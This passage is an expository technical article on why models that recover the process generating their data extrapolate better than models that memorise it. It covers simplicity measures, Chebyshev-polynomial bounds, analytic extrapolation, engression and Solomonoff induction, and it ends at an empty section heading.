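# Why models that recover the process behind their data can extrapolate better than models that memorise it

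## Fitting data, extrapolating, and recovering the process behind the data

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. For almost any set of examples, many functions match equally well, but their outputs may differ widely on inputs unlike those examples. Some of these functions follow the generating process, the rule or mechanism that produced the data, while others do little more than reproduce the examples. The difference matters when someone uses a model in conditions its training data did not cover. Researchers have long hoped that a preference for simple functions leads training to the generating process, but whether it does depends on the data, the learner and what "simple" means.

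Different models can fit the same data perfectly. For example, the line y = x passes through the points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). So does the cubic y = x + x(x−1)(x−2), because the added product is zero when x is 0, 1 or 2. A lookup table, the extreme case of memorising, also reproduces the data perfectly, because it stores the three pairs and returns the stored output whenever an input matches.

| Model | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 | x = 5 |
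|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Cubic | 0 | 1 | 1.125 | 2 | 65 |
| Lookup table | 0 | 1 | no entry | 2 | no entry |

At x = 5 the product is 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, so the cubic gives 65 where the line gives 5. Multiplying the product by a constant c keeps the values at the three points the same but changes the prediction at x = 5 to 5 + 60c, which can be any number. The lookup table has no entry for x = 5, so it needs a default rule, such as returning the output of the nearest stored input, which gives 2.

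The three points don't determine whether the line or the cubic is correct, though most people would bet on the line. If the cubic generated the data, a learner that chose the line for its simplicity would make a prediction that is off by 60 at x = 5.

### Training range and extrapolation

Training examples are drawn from a probability distribution called the training distribution. A model's in-distribution error is its average error on new examples from that distribution, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) error is its average error on examples from a different one. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) writes the OOD condition as P_tr(X,Y) ≠ P_te(X,Y), where the subscripts stand for training and test, and adds that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training one. OOD generalisation therefore always requires some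 assumption about what stays the same.

This is a broad notion. The users of a product may change their preferences over time, to take an example from *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), and then the same kinds of input arrive with different correct outputs. Or the same inputs may arrive in different proportions. Extrapolation is narrower and harder. The training range is the set of inputs that the training data can contain (mathematicians say the support of the training distribution), and extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, turn this into a number. Take all inputs of interest, remove the training range, choose a distribution P over what remains, and average the loss ℓ between the model f and the true function g:

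extrapolation error = E over x from P of ℓ(f(x), g(x)).

If the loss is squared error, the true function is y = x, and all of P's probability is on x = 5, then the cubic has an extrapolation error of 60² = 3,600. Its error on the three training points is zero.

Experimenters can test for the two kinds of shift separately. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of neural networks that write programs, uses one set of splits that changes how densely the training data cover a region and another that puts test cases where the training distribution has zero probability. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for recovering the equations of surfaces, takes training inputs from [−5, 5] along each axis and test inputs from the bands [−10, −5] and [5, 10]. Many of the expressions that methods recover on this benchmark are accurate within the training range but wrong outside it.

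Some researchers use "extrapolation" more loosely, which causes some confusion. They apply it to any test point outside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. With many input dimensions, most new points fall outside that hull, as *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes, even when they come from the training distribution. A model can therefore succeed on such points without ever leaving the training range.

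Practitioners in machine learning usually shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest. The test examples therefore follow the training distribution, so the test does not measure extrapolation. If inputs in the three-point example can only be 0, 1 or 2, the line, the cubic and the lookup table all get perfect test scores. If inputs can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the lookup table fails, but the cubic stays within 0.385 of the line, and moderate noise in a small sample could hide a gap of that size.

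Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, measured the same effect on trained networks. They trained two networks of identical architecture to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π. One took x as its input and the other took the pair (sin x, cos x). Both had a relative error of 0.3% inside the training range. Between π and 3π, the error of the first network rose to 155.9%, while the error of the second stayed at 0.3%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the second network was given the answer, sin x, as an input and did not have to discover that the curve repeats. The result still shows how poorly error inside the training range predicts error outside it.

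### What breaks the tie

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner arrive at one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well, such as the line rather than the cubic. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as all the assumptions a model incorporates, including its architecture. Aguilar and colleagues use the term "structural commitment" for the combination of input features, output transformation and model class. Their two sine networks differ only in the input features.

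Engineers introduce some of this bias deliberately, for example by supplying sines and cosines, but some of it arises without anyone designing it. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the puzzle that led researchers to look for this undesigned bias. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image classifiers could memorise entirely random labels, yet the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. One explanation is a simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards solutions of low complexity. The essay cites work by Valle Pérez and colleagues in which randomly chosen network parameters were exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. It also notes that simpler functions do not always generalise better, and that in complicated settings it is hard even to say which function is simpler.

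### What "world model" means

In the three-point example, the generating process is a formula. For images, text or video, it is more natural to think of hidden causes, called latent variables. A short clip of a moving ball contains many thousands of pixel values, but a few numbers (where the ball started, how fast it moved, how big it is) may determine all of them.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, build a definition on this picture. Latent variables z come from some distribution, and an invertible function ψ turns them into observed data, x = ψ(z). A representation Φ is a function that maps x back into the space of latent variables. It learns the world model, up to a set of permitted transformations, if that set contains a single T such that

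Φ(x) = T(z) for every z that can occur.

If T leaves z unchanged, Φ recovers the latent variables exactly. If T may be linear, a representation that lists the ball's speed before its position, or gives its size in inches, still counts as a world model. T has to be simple. Because ψ is invertible, any lossless re-encoding of the pixels is an invertible function of z, so if T could be any invertible function, a compressed video file would also count as a world model.

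The definition covers only values of z that have some probability of occurring, so it does not by itself guarantee anything about balls faster than any in the data. Data alone also generally do not determine z uniquely, which means z is not identifiable from them. One can convert the latent variables into independent Gaussian ("bell curve") variables, rotate those, which leaves their distribution unchanged, and convert back. The scrambled variables explain the observations exactly as well as the true ones. Identifying z therefore requires further assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a preference for low complexity can be enough when a learner trains on many suitable tasks.

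Other researchers use "world model" differently. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, it means a model that predicts what happens next given the agent's actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularised this usage in *World Models*, where they trained a large network to compress and predict a game environment, then trained a small controller that relied on it. Language-model researchers usually say a network has a world model if they can read the state of the world from its internal activations, such as the board position in a network that predicts Othello moves. Video researchers emphasise generating future frames, though *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reserves the term for systems that learn how a scene's state evolves, not generators that aim for plausible footage.

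Researchers disagree about which of these should be called a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to whether understanding or prediction comes first, and takes the view that understanding does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly enough to suit nearly everyone, as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics.

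The definitions useful for extrapolation are based on what happens inside the model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a table of move sequences could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game. They require a simple map from the network's activations to a simplified state of the world. They also require evidence that an equally simple map could not read that state directly from the raw input, and that the represented state affects the output. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they do not require the network to recover everything behind the data, so a single neuron that tracks the sentiment of a product review can count as a world model.

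### Measuring simplicity

Choosing the simplest model that fits requires a measure of complexity. The most general one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string and then halts. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The other records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

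The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, such as LISP and Python (the example in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025), the lengths differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. The constant hardly matters for a very long string, but it can outweigh everything else when there are only three data points. Grünwald warns that on small samples the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, is also uncomputable, because no program can find the shortest program for every string.

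Description length is the practical substitute. One fixes a more restricted code and picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that specify the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number that specify the data D with its help. A poor fit makes the second term large, since the code has to spell out the errors. The line and the cubic both fit the three points exactly, so only L(H) separates them. Multiplied out, the cubic is x³ − 3x² + 3x, and in a code that lists coefficients it costs more than x. The lookup table is barely longer than either formula at three points. At a million points it is enormous, while the line still costs the same two coefficients. Yet all this rests on the code, and as Grünwald stresses, one hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another.

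Degree is the easiest of these measures to work with. It is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term of a polynomial, or the highest power if there is only one variable, so the line has degree 1 and the cubic degree 3. It also applies to functions of binary inputs. If every variable is either −1 or 1, its square is always 1, and any function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct variables. The larger of two such inputs, for example, is

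max(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂,

which has degree 2. Zhang and colleagues work with degree because one can compute it, and suggest viewing it as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. The approximation is loose. The product of n binary variables has the highest degree possible, n, although a very short program computes it.

Degree also depends on the choice of basis, the building blocks from which functions are assembled. With u = x − 1 and v = y − 1, the line becomes v = u and the cubic becomes v = u³, and both pass through the three points, where u is −1, 0 and 1. If the learner is given w = u³ as its input instead of x, the cubic becomes v = w, which has degree 1, while the line becomes the cube root of w, which is not a polynomial of any degree. A learner that minimises degree in w will therefore choose the cubic, the simplest explanation by its own measure, and predict 65 at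 x = 5. The architecture of a neural network involves a choice of this kind, which Zhang and colleagues analyse as a choice of basis.

### Between memorising and recovering the process

Most trained networks fall somewhere between a lookup table and the true formula. Local curve fitting is close to the lookup table. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of these units computes straight pieces joined at corners. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with ten such units trained on samples of x² between −1 and 4. It came fairly close to the curve throughout that range, with a largest error of 0.270, but matched it exactly only at the isolated points where the two crossed. Past its last corner, such a network continues in a straight line while x² curves away. It improves on a lookup table because it can produce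 outputs for inputs it has not seen, but those outputs are accurate only where training points constrain it.

A shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, may be a simple rule that applies to any picture, but it is not the rule that makes something a cow. Geirhos and colleagues sort solutions by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples, a shortcut also works on held-out examples, and the intended solution keeps working when the distribution changes.

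Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the generating process, and that an accurate approximation does not count. This is a fair warning about x², but it seems too strict as a general rule, because an approximation's usefulness depends on how far it is extrapolated and how much error the user can tolerate. If a model fits a line with slope 1.01 when the true slope is 1, its error is 0.05 at x = 5 and 10 at x = 1,000, and many users would accept the smaller error.

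A model can also memorise some of its data while learning the process behind it. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measure in bits how much a model stores about its particular dataset, which they call unintended memorisation, and how much it stores about the process that generated the data, which they call generalisation. Random bit strings have no pattern to learn, so everything a model stores about them is memorisation, and GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorised until that capacity was full. With still more data, memorisation fell as the models learned general patterns instead. The true process behind English text is unknown, so the researchers used a larger language model in its place. These results are for text from the training distribution and don't measure extrapolation.

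Memorising is not always harmful. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that a model that stores the penguin as an exception can keep a simpler rule for other birds. Networks that have a world model can also use heuristics. Li and colleagues cite close studies of the Othello network, which found that it relied on a variety of brittle heuristics to predict moves even though it represented the board internally.

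## Theory: why a good fit inside the training range does not settle what lies outside

In the three-point example, enough data between 0 and 2 would show whether the line or the cubic is right. Other pairs of functions would take an impractical amount of data to separate, and some pairs agree everywhere in the training range, so no amount of data from that range could separate them. A guarantee about inputs outside the range therefore requires an assumption about the process that generated the data. For several such assumptions, mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely how far the guarantee extends.

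### Telling two candidate processes apart

Aguilar and colleagues analyse a very favourable case. Someone has already narrowed the possible processes down to two functions, P₁ and P₂, and only has to choose between them using n samples from the training range. Each sample is the true function's value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The root-mean-square gap between the two functions, averaged over the training distribution, is at most ε. A method that always answers P₁ is right whenever P₁ is true, so the interesting quantity is a method's success rate in the worse of the two cases. Aguilar and colleagues prove that this rate is never above

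Φ(t/2), where t = √n · ε/σ

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If ε is zero the limit is Φ(0) = ½, the same as tossing a coin.

The case of a single sample shows where the formula comes from. Suppose P₁ predicts 0 at some input and P₂ predicts ε. The best rule picks whichever prediction is closer to the observed value. It fails only if the noise exceeds ε/2 in the wrong direction, so it succeeds with probability Φ(ε/2σ). Averaging n such samples reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σ/√n, which is why t contains √n. The full proof also covers cases where the gap between the two predictions varies from input to input.

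If ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, then with 100 samples t = 1 and the limit is Φ(0.5), about 69%. With 1,000 samples the limit is about 94%. With 10,000 samples t = 10, and the limit is so close to 100% that it no longer matters. The limit applies to every method that uses only these samples, including those based on training loss, error on held-out data from the same range, or cross-validation (holding out each part of the data in turn).

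The number of samples needed grows with the square of σ/ε. Aguilar and colleagues compare sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, the sum of the first five nonzero terms of its power series. Between −π and π, the root-mean-square gap is 0.0016. With σ = 0.1, the limit reaches 95% only at about 42,000 samples. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

When samples are plentiful or noise is low, the theorem no longer sets a limit, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to several of their own experiments. But more data does not solve the problem in general. Let b be the upper edge of the training range, and let P₂ equal P₁ up to b and P₁ + (x − b) after it. The two are identical throughout the training range, so ε is exactly zero, and no number of samples, however clean, can make the choice between them better than chance.

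A little data from just past the edge can help far more than extra data from inside the range. Suppose the gap between the candidates is at least r·u at distance u beyond b. Over a strip of width δ, the average of u² is δ²/3, so the root-mean-square gap is at least rδ/√3. A strip of width √3·ε/r is therefore wide enough for the gap to be as large as it was inside the range. With r = 1, σ = 0.1 and 100 evenly spaced samples from a strip of width 0.1, the best test is right at least 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 69% for 100 samples from inside the range. Someone who can't collect new data can imitate this by training on the middle of the existing range and testing on its outer edge. But the strip extends the range only slightly, and candidates that also agree on the strip but differ further out are as hard to separate as before.

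This result differs from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Wolpert considered a world where every assignment of outputs to inputs is equally likely. In that world the outputs in the training data carry no information about any other output, so all learning algorithms have the same average error away from the training examples. If we assume instead that nearby inputs have similar outputs, the training data becomes informative about other outputs, but this assumption doesn't distinguish the sine from its Taylor polynomial, since both are smooth. Data from outside the training range would distinguish them, but in Wolpert's world it would still carry no information about the inputs not yet seen.

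Aguilar and colleagues conclude that assuming more regularity does not help. This is right for smoothness but too broad if "regularity" covers any general property. For example, knowing that the true function stays between −1 and 1 for every input rules out the Taylor polynomial. Aguilar and colleagues would count that knowledge as part of the modeller's structural commitment, and the samples do not supply it.

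### Models with the same test loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a similar argument about language models that holds even with unlimited data. With enough data, a large model may reach the lowest possible loss on held-out test examples as well as on its training data. They call this the saturation regime, a term they credit to Liu and colleagues (2023). Many different models can share that lowest test loss, so the loss cannot determine how a model behaves on out-of-distribution inputs.

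Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the theory measures their error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This compares the probabilities a model assigns with the true ones, weighting each sequence by its true probability. Sequences that never occur get no weight, so two models can treat them completely differently and have identical loss.

Their example is a small formal language whose strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. It has two rules. The numbers of a's and b's must be equal, and no a can come after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training or in ordinary test data. A model could still follow the first rule by continuing with bb, but the loss does not depend on whether it does. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it rule-breaking prompts of length 8. Its completions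 equalised the two counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network's never did. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on data meant to teach the first rule for such prompts and the other on data meant to spoil it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they followed the first rule at widely different rates.

The two extra models took deliberate effort to produce, so they don't show that ordinary training gives such varied results. But they show that the 43.7% came from an inductive bias of the network and its training, because the test loss did not favour any of the models over the others.

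Almost any prompt has some small probability in real text, but a near-perfect fit can still leave the answers to rare prompts undetermined. Reizinger and colleagues show this using a mathematical model of text in which in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) provably works. For any positive tolerance, however small, they construct a second distribution whose KL divergence from the first is within that tolerance but which gives wrong answers to prompts containing such examples once the prompts are long enough. These long prompts are so rare that wrong answers to them barely change the KL divergence, which is an average over all text. The proof shows that such distributions exist but leaves open whether training would ever find one.

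### How fast two polynomials can part

A guarantee about extrapolation requires excluding some functions in advance. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) defines a measure of how much a given exclusion achieves, called the extrapolation uncertainty of the remaining class of functions. It is the largest disagreement, at distance at most δ outside the training range, between any two functions in the class that agree exactly on that range. It is zero for linear functions, because two lines that agree on an interval are the same line. It is 2Lδ for functions whose slope is at most L in size, since one function may rise by Lδ past the edge while the other falls by the same amount. It is infinite for functions that only have to be increasing.

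If two polynomials of degree at most n agree on an interval, they agree everywhere, because their difference has infinitely many zeros and only the zero polynomial can have that many. But a model fitted to noisy data will usually match the true function only to within some small ε, so we also need to know how quickly an error of that size can grow outside the interval.

The answer involves the Chebyshev polynomials, defined by

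T₀(x) = 1, T₁(x) = x, T_k(x) = 2x·T_{k−1}(x) − T_{k−2}(x).

*Sketching and Streaming Entropy via Approximation Theory* (2008) lists the relevant properties of T_n. Between −1 and 1, T_n stays between −1 and 1 and alternates between those two values at n + 1 points. Outside the interval it grows quickly. At x = 2, the recurrence gives 1, 2, 7, 26, 97, 362, 1,351, 5,042, 18,817 and 70,226 for T₀ to T₉.

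Chebyshev's inequality, in the form that *Convergence rate for weighted polynomial approximation on the real line* (2020) gives, is that no polynomial of degree n that stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1] can exceed T_n in size anywhere outside. Now let p and q be polynomials of degree at most n that differ by at most ε on [−1, 1]. Dividing their difference by ε gives a polynomial that stays between −1 and 1 there, so for any x outside the interval

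|p(x) − q(x)| ≤ ε · T_n(|x|).

The proof works by counting zeros. Let D = (p − q)/ε and suppose that |D| were larger than T_n at some point x₀ > 1. Let c = T_n(x₀)/D(x₀), which lies strictly between −1 and 1. The polynomial T_n − cD is zero at x₀. At the n + 1 points where T_n is 1 or −1, cD is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so T_n − cD has the same sign as T_n. These signs alternate, so T_n − cD has a zero in each of the n gaps between the points. Including x₀, it has at least n + 1 zeros, more than a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n can have. The same argument works for x₀ < −1 by symmetry.

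This table gives the largest possible disagreement if two polynomials differ by at most 0.01 on [−1, 1]:

| Maximum degree | x = 1.1 | x = 2 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.26 | 4.85 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 702 | 4.6 million |

These values are attainable, since q and q + ε·T_n differ by exactly this much. The line and the cubic from the three-point example come fairly close to the bound. They differ by at most 0.385 between 0 and 2, and by 60 at x = 5. Shifting the range to [−1, 1] moves x = 5 to 4, where the bound is 0.385 × T₃(4) = 0.385 × 244, or about 94.

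The proof used the size of D only at the n + 1 points where T_n is 1 or −1. For cubics, these are −1, −½, ½ and 1. If a cubic model is within ε of the true cubic at those four inputs, it is within 26ε at x = 2. Agreement at fewer than four inputs gives no such guarantee, which is why the line and the cubic could agree exactly at three inputs and still differ elsewhere.

Limiting a model's complexity therefore limits its extrapolation error, and a tighter limit on complexity gives a much tighter bound on the error. Without a limit on degree, the error at any point outside the range is unbounded, even for a nearly perfect fit. T_n(2) grows by a factor of about 3.7 with each extra degree, so two polynomials that agree to one part in a billion on [−1, 1] can differ by more than 1 at x = 2 once the degree reaches 17. The bound is also guaranteed only if the true function is in the class, so a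 modeller who fits a cubic to data from a degree-9 process cannot rely on the second row of the table.

### Functions with infinitely many terms

Functions such as eˣ and 1/(1 + x²) are not polynomials, but they are analytic, meaning that near each point they equal a convergent power series. In one sense analytic functions are ideal for extrapolation, because exact values at every point of an interval, however short, determine the function everywhere it can be extended analytically.

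This guarantee disappears when the data are imperfect. *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) explains that the problem is ill-posed, so an arbitrarily small error in the data can cause an arbitrarily large error in the answer. For example, the analytic function ε·T_n, where T_n is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n, never exceeds ε in size on [−1, 1], but at any fixed point outside that interval it grows without limit as n increases. Trefethen notes that if the function is also known to stay within a fixed bound over some region of the complex plane, the problem is only ill-conditioned, meaning that errors grow at a controlled rate.

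Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, work out how far one can extrapolate under this kind of assumption. They suppose that the true function f extends to an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, and that |f| is at most Q inside it. The semi-axes of the ellipse add up to ρ > 1. The data are equally spaced samples of f on [−1, 1], each wrong by at most ε.

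Under these assumptions f is a sum of terms a_k·T_k(x), and the coefficient a_k is at most 2Q/ρᵏ in size. So the function has no maximum degree, but its high-degree terms must be small. Outside the interval, T_k(x) is at most zᵏ, where z = x + √(x² − 1). The terms keep shrinking as long as z < ρ, which is the same as

x < (ρ + 1/ρ)/2.

This is the point where the ellipse crosses the real axis. Under the assumptions, f can become infinite there, so no method can guarantee any accuracy beyond it.

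Demanet and Townsend fit a polynomial of some degree M by least squares, and have to choose M. Leaving out the terms above M costs an error of roughly Q(z/ρ)ᴹ, which shrinks as M grows. The errors in the samples contribute roughly ε·zᴹ, which grows. The two balance when ρᴹ = Q/ε. If one ignores constants and logarithmic factors, the resulting error is

Q · (ε/Q)^α, with α = 1 − log z / log ρ.

The exponent α is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 at the end of the permitted interval. For example, if ρ = 4, Q = 1 and the samples are accurate to one part in a million, the interval ends at 2.125. At x = 1.25, z is 2 and α is ½, so the error is around 0.001. At x = 5/3, z is 3 and the error is around 0.06. The best polynomial has degree 9, and about 400 samples are enough. More samples would not help if the errors are as unfavourable as the assumption allows. If the errors are independent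 random noise, averaging helps, and it is possible in principle to extrapolate to any accuracy within the interval, but the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the degree.

No other method can do substantially better. Demanet and Townsend prove this by constructing a function g that is smaller than ε on [−1, 1] but grows outside it at the same rate as their error bound. Samples with errors of size ε cannot distinguish g from the zero function, so any procedure must be wrong by at least half of g(x) for one of the two. The proof covers nonlinear procedures, which would include neural networks. Aguilar and colleagues' argument has the same structure, but here the assumptions limit how much the two functions can differ.

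The permitted interval can be short even when the function is smooth for all real x. For example, 1/(1 + x²) becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers i and −i. This limits ρ to 1 + √2, so the interval ends at √2, about 1.41.

If f is analytic and bounded in a long strip around the real axis, extrapolation can go only a little further. Trefethen shows that the number of correct digits falls like exp(−πx/2), where x is the distance extrapolated, in units of half the strip's width. Sixteen correct digits fall to about three after one unit and to less than one after two.

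### Many inputs and whole functions as inputs

Real problems often have dozens of inputs. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) extends the theory of Demanet and Townsend to any number of inputs, even infinitely many. Most earlier theory bounds the error on the test distribution by the error on the training distribution plus a distance between the two distributions, so the bound never falls below that distance, however much data there is. Adcock and colleagues instead multiply the training error by a ratio. For a given class of models, this is the largest possible ratio of the disagreement between two models on the test range to their average disagreement on the training range. For polynomials of degree n in one variable and a test range of [−ω, ω], the ratio is at most n·zⁿ with z = ω + √(ω² − 1), which is essentially the growth of T_n again. If the ratio is moderate,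 reducing the training error reduces the extrapolation error too.

Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in every variable, and test inputs may follow any distribution at all within a larger box. The main assumption is again that the function extends analytically into the complex plane and stays bounded there. It must also become less sensitive from one variable to the next. A number p between 0 and 1 describes how fast the sensitivity falls, with smaller p meaning faster. If a further condition on the size of the box holds, the worst error anywhere in the box shrinks with the number of samples m roughly as

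m^(1 − 1/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a term for noise. So p = ½ gives an error proportional to 1/m, and p = ⅔ gives 1/√m.

The theorem guarantees a faster rate over a shorter distance. Suppose the function extends analytically up to 8 when all variables are stretched equally. If the sensitivities fall fast enough for each rate, the theorem guarantees the 1/m rate only for boxes of up to about 1.25 in each direction, and the 1/√m rate only up to about 1.59. The box can also be longer in some directions than in others, and if the later variables matter little enough, the permitted distance can grow without limit from one variable to the next.

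Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality", but extrapolation does not become easier as the number of inputs grows. The loss from extrapolating is smaller because error inside the training range already falls more slowly. In one dimension, that error can fall exponentially, and stable extrapolation slows the rate to a power of the sample size. With infinitely many variables, the error inside the range falls only as a power of the sample size, and for boxes of constant size, extrapolation keeps the same power.

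The same theorem covers operators, which take a whole function as input and return another, such as the map from a fluid's initial state to its later motion. One can write the input function as a sum of standard waves and treat the size of each wave as one variable. Functions rougher than those in training have larger high-frequency waves, so they lie outside the training range in the later, high-frequency variables, where the theory permits the largest extensions. A model trained on smooth inputs can therefore come with a guarantee for rough ones if the operator is smooth enough.

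The guarantees apply to unusual models. The polynomial method in the theorem is generally impractical to compute, and its neural-network version uses special architectures whose hidden weights are restricted to certain values chosen to imitate polynomials. Both require the size of the test box in advance. Experiments with more ordinary methods gave better results than the theory predicts. For one function of 32 variables, the theory gives no convergence once the box size reaches 1.343, but the error of a practical polynomial method still fell steadily at 1.6 and 1.8. The error of standard networks trained on a six-variable model of an electrical circuit also fell outside the training range, but more slowly, roughly as m^(−0.19) in a box of size 1.3 compared with m^(−0.4) inside the range. These are particular well-behaved functions, so the worst case could still be as bad as the theory allows.

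### Using noise to see past the edge

In the comparison by Shen and Meinshausen, increasing functions had infinite extrapolation uncertainty. Shen and Meinshausen also found a way to make these functions predictable, which depends on where the noise enters and doesn't require a limit on degree or an extension into the complex plane.

The usual model in statistics is Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η is added to the output. Shen and Meinshausen consider Y = g(X + η), where the noise is added to the input. An input at the edge of the training range then sometimes produces the value of g at a point beyond the edge, so the spread of the outputs contains information about g outside the range.

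Suppose g is increasing, the noise has median zero, and the training range runs from 0 to 2. The median output at x is g(x), and the 90th percentile of the output is g(x + h), where h is the 90th percentile of the noise. If the 90th percentile at x = 0.5 equals the median at x = 1.5, then h must be 1. The 90th percentile at x = 2 is then g(3), the value of g at a point well outside the training range.

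Shen and Meinshausen study outputs Y produced by adding noise to the input x and then applying a function g. They prove that if g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable and the noise can be arbitrarily large, the distributions of Y inside the training range determine its distribution for every x. If the noise is instead added to the output of g, the same assumptions on g leave the uncertainty outside the training range infinite. Their method, engression, trains a neural network to match the whole distribution of outputs at each input. Ordinary regression estimates only the mean or a single percentile, so it discards the information needed to extrapolate this way. The theorem assumes unlimited data, but extremely large noise values are very rare in any finite sample, so in practice engression can extrapolate only a limited distance. If the noise has a maximum size, the outputs determine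 g only up to that distance beyond the training range.

If g is nonlinear, data inside the range can partly test the assumption, because noise that disturbs the input makes outputs vary more where g is steep, whereas noise added to the output gives the same spread everywhere. For the quadratic models that Shen and Meinshausen analyse in detail, engression falls back to a straight-line fit when the assumption is false, which is a relatively mild failure. They also tested engression on air-quality measurements, predicting one pollutant from another after training on the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. Its predictions stayed accurate for some distance past the edge of the training range and then drifted moderately, while those from ordinary regression with the same networks scattered widely as soon as they were outside the range.

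*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* applies the idea to combinations, for example to predict the effect of two drugs together from data on each drug alone. Its theorems also assume monotonicity, along with an additive structure and noise that enters before the interaction. Its neural networks, like those of the original engression method, do not enforce all the conditions the proofs require, so the guarantees may not hold for the trained models.

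## Theory: when preferring the simplest explanation gives correct extrapolation

A limit on degree or growth makes extrapolation possible by excluding every function that exceeds it. The alternative is to exclude almost nothing and give simpler explanations more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general version of this idea, Solomonoff induction, in 1964. Its error bound holds even if the inputs change completely partway through.

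### Solomonoff induction

A Solomonoff learner considers every program that might have generated the data. A program L bits long starts with weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner predicts each new outcome by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. After observing the outcome, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that outcome.

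The bound measures error by log loss. A learner that gave probability p to the actual outcome loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0 for a fully confident correct prediction and 1 for an even guess. Suppose the data come from a program μ whose length is K bits. The learner's probability M for any sequence of outcomes is a weighted sum over all programs. One term of that sum belongs to μ, so

M(outcomes) ≥ 2^(−K) · μ(outcomes).

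Taking logarithms gives

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of μ + K.

Even someone who knew μ would incur μ's own loss, because it comes from randomness in the data. The learner's expected excess loss is therefore at most K bits in total, however long the data continue. If μ involves no randomness, its own loss is zero. The learner loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct outcome a probability of ½ or less, so if μ's program is 1,000 bits long, this can happen at most 1,000 times.

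*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) presents the bound for a single sequence, where the learner predicts each symbol from the ones before it. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), an Alignment Forum post, extends it to inputs with labels. The derivation never uses the probabilities of the inputs, so the inputs can come from one distribution for the first million examples and another after that.

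For example, suppose all training inputs are below 100. One program applies the same rule to every input. Another applies the rule below 100 and gives the opposite answer above it. This exception takes 20 extra bits to write, so the second program starts with 2^(−20), or about a millionth, of the first program's weight. Both programs give the same probabilities to the training data, so this ratio stays the same no matter how much training data arrives. If these were the only two programs, the learner would give the rule's answer a probability of 99.9999% at the first input above 100.

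If the exception is real, the learner loses about 20 bits on that input. The plain rule is then ruled out, and the learner makes no further mistakes. The full mixture contains many other exceptions, and together they weigh more than any single one. But if the rule is true and K bits long, the learner loses at most K bits to all of them combined.

### What the bound leaves open

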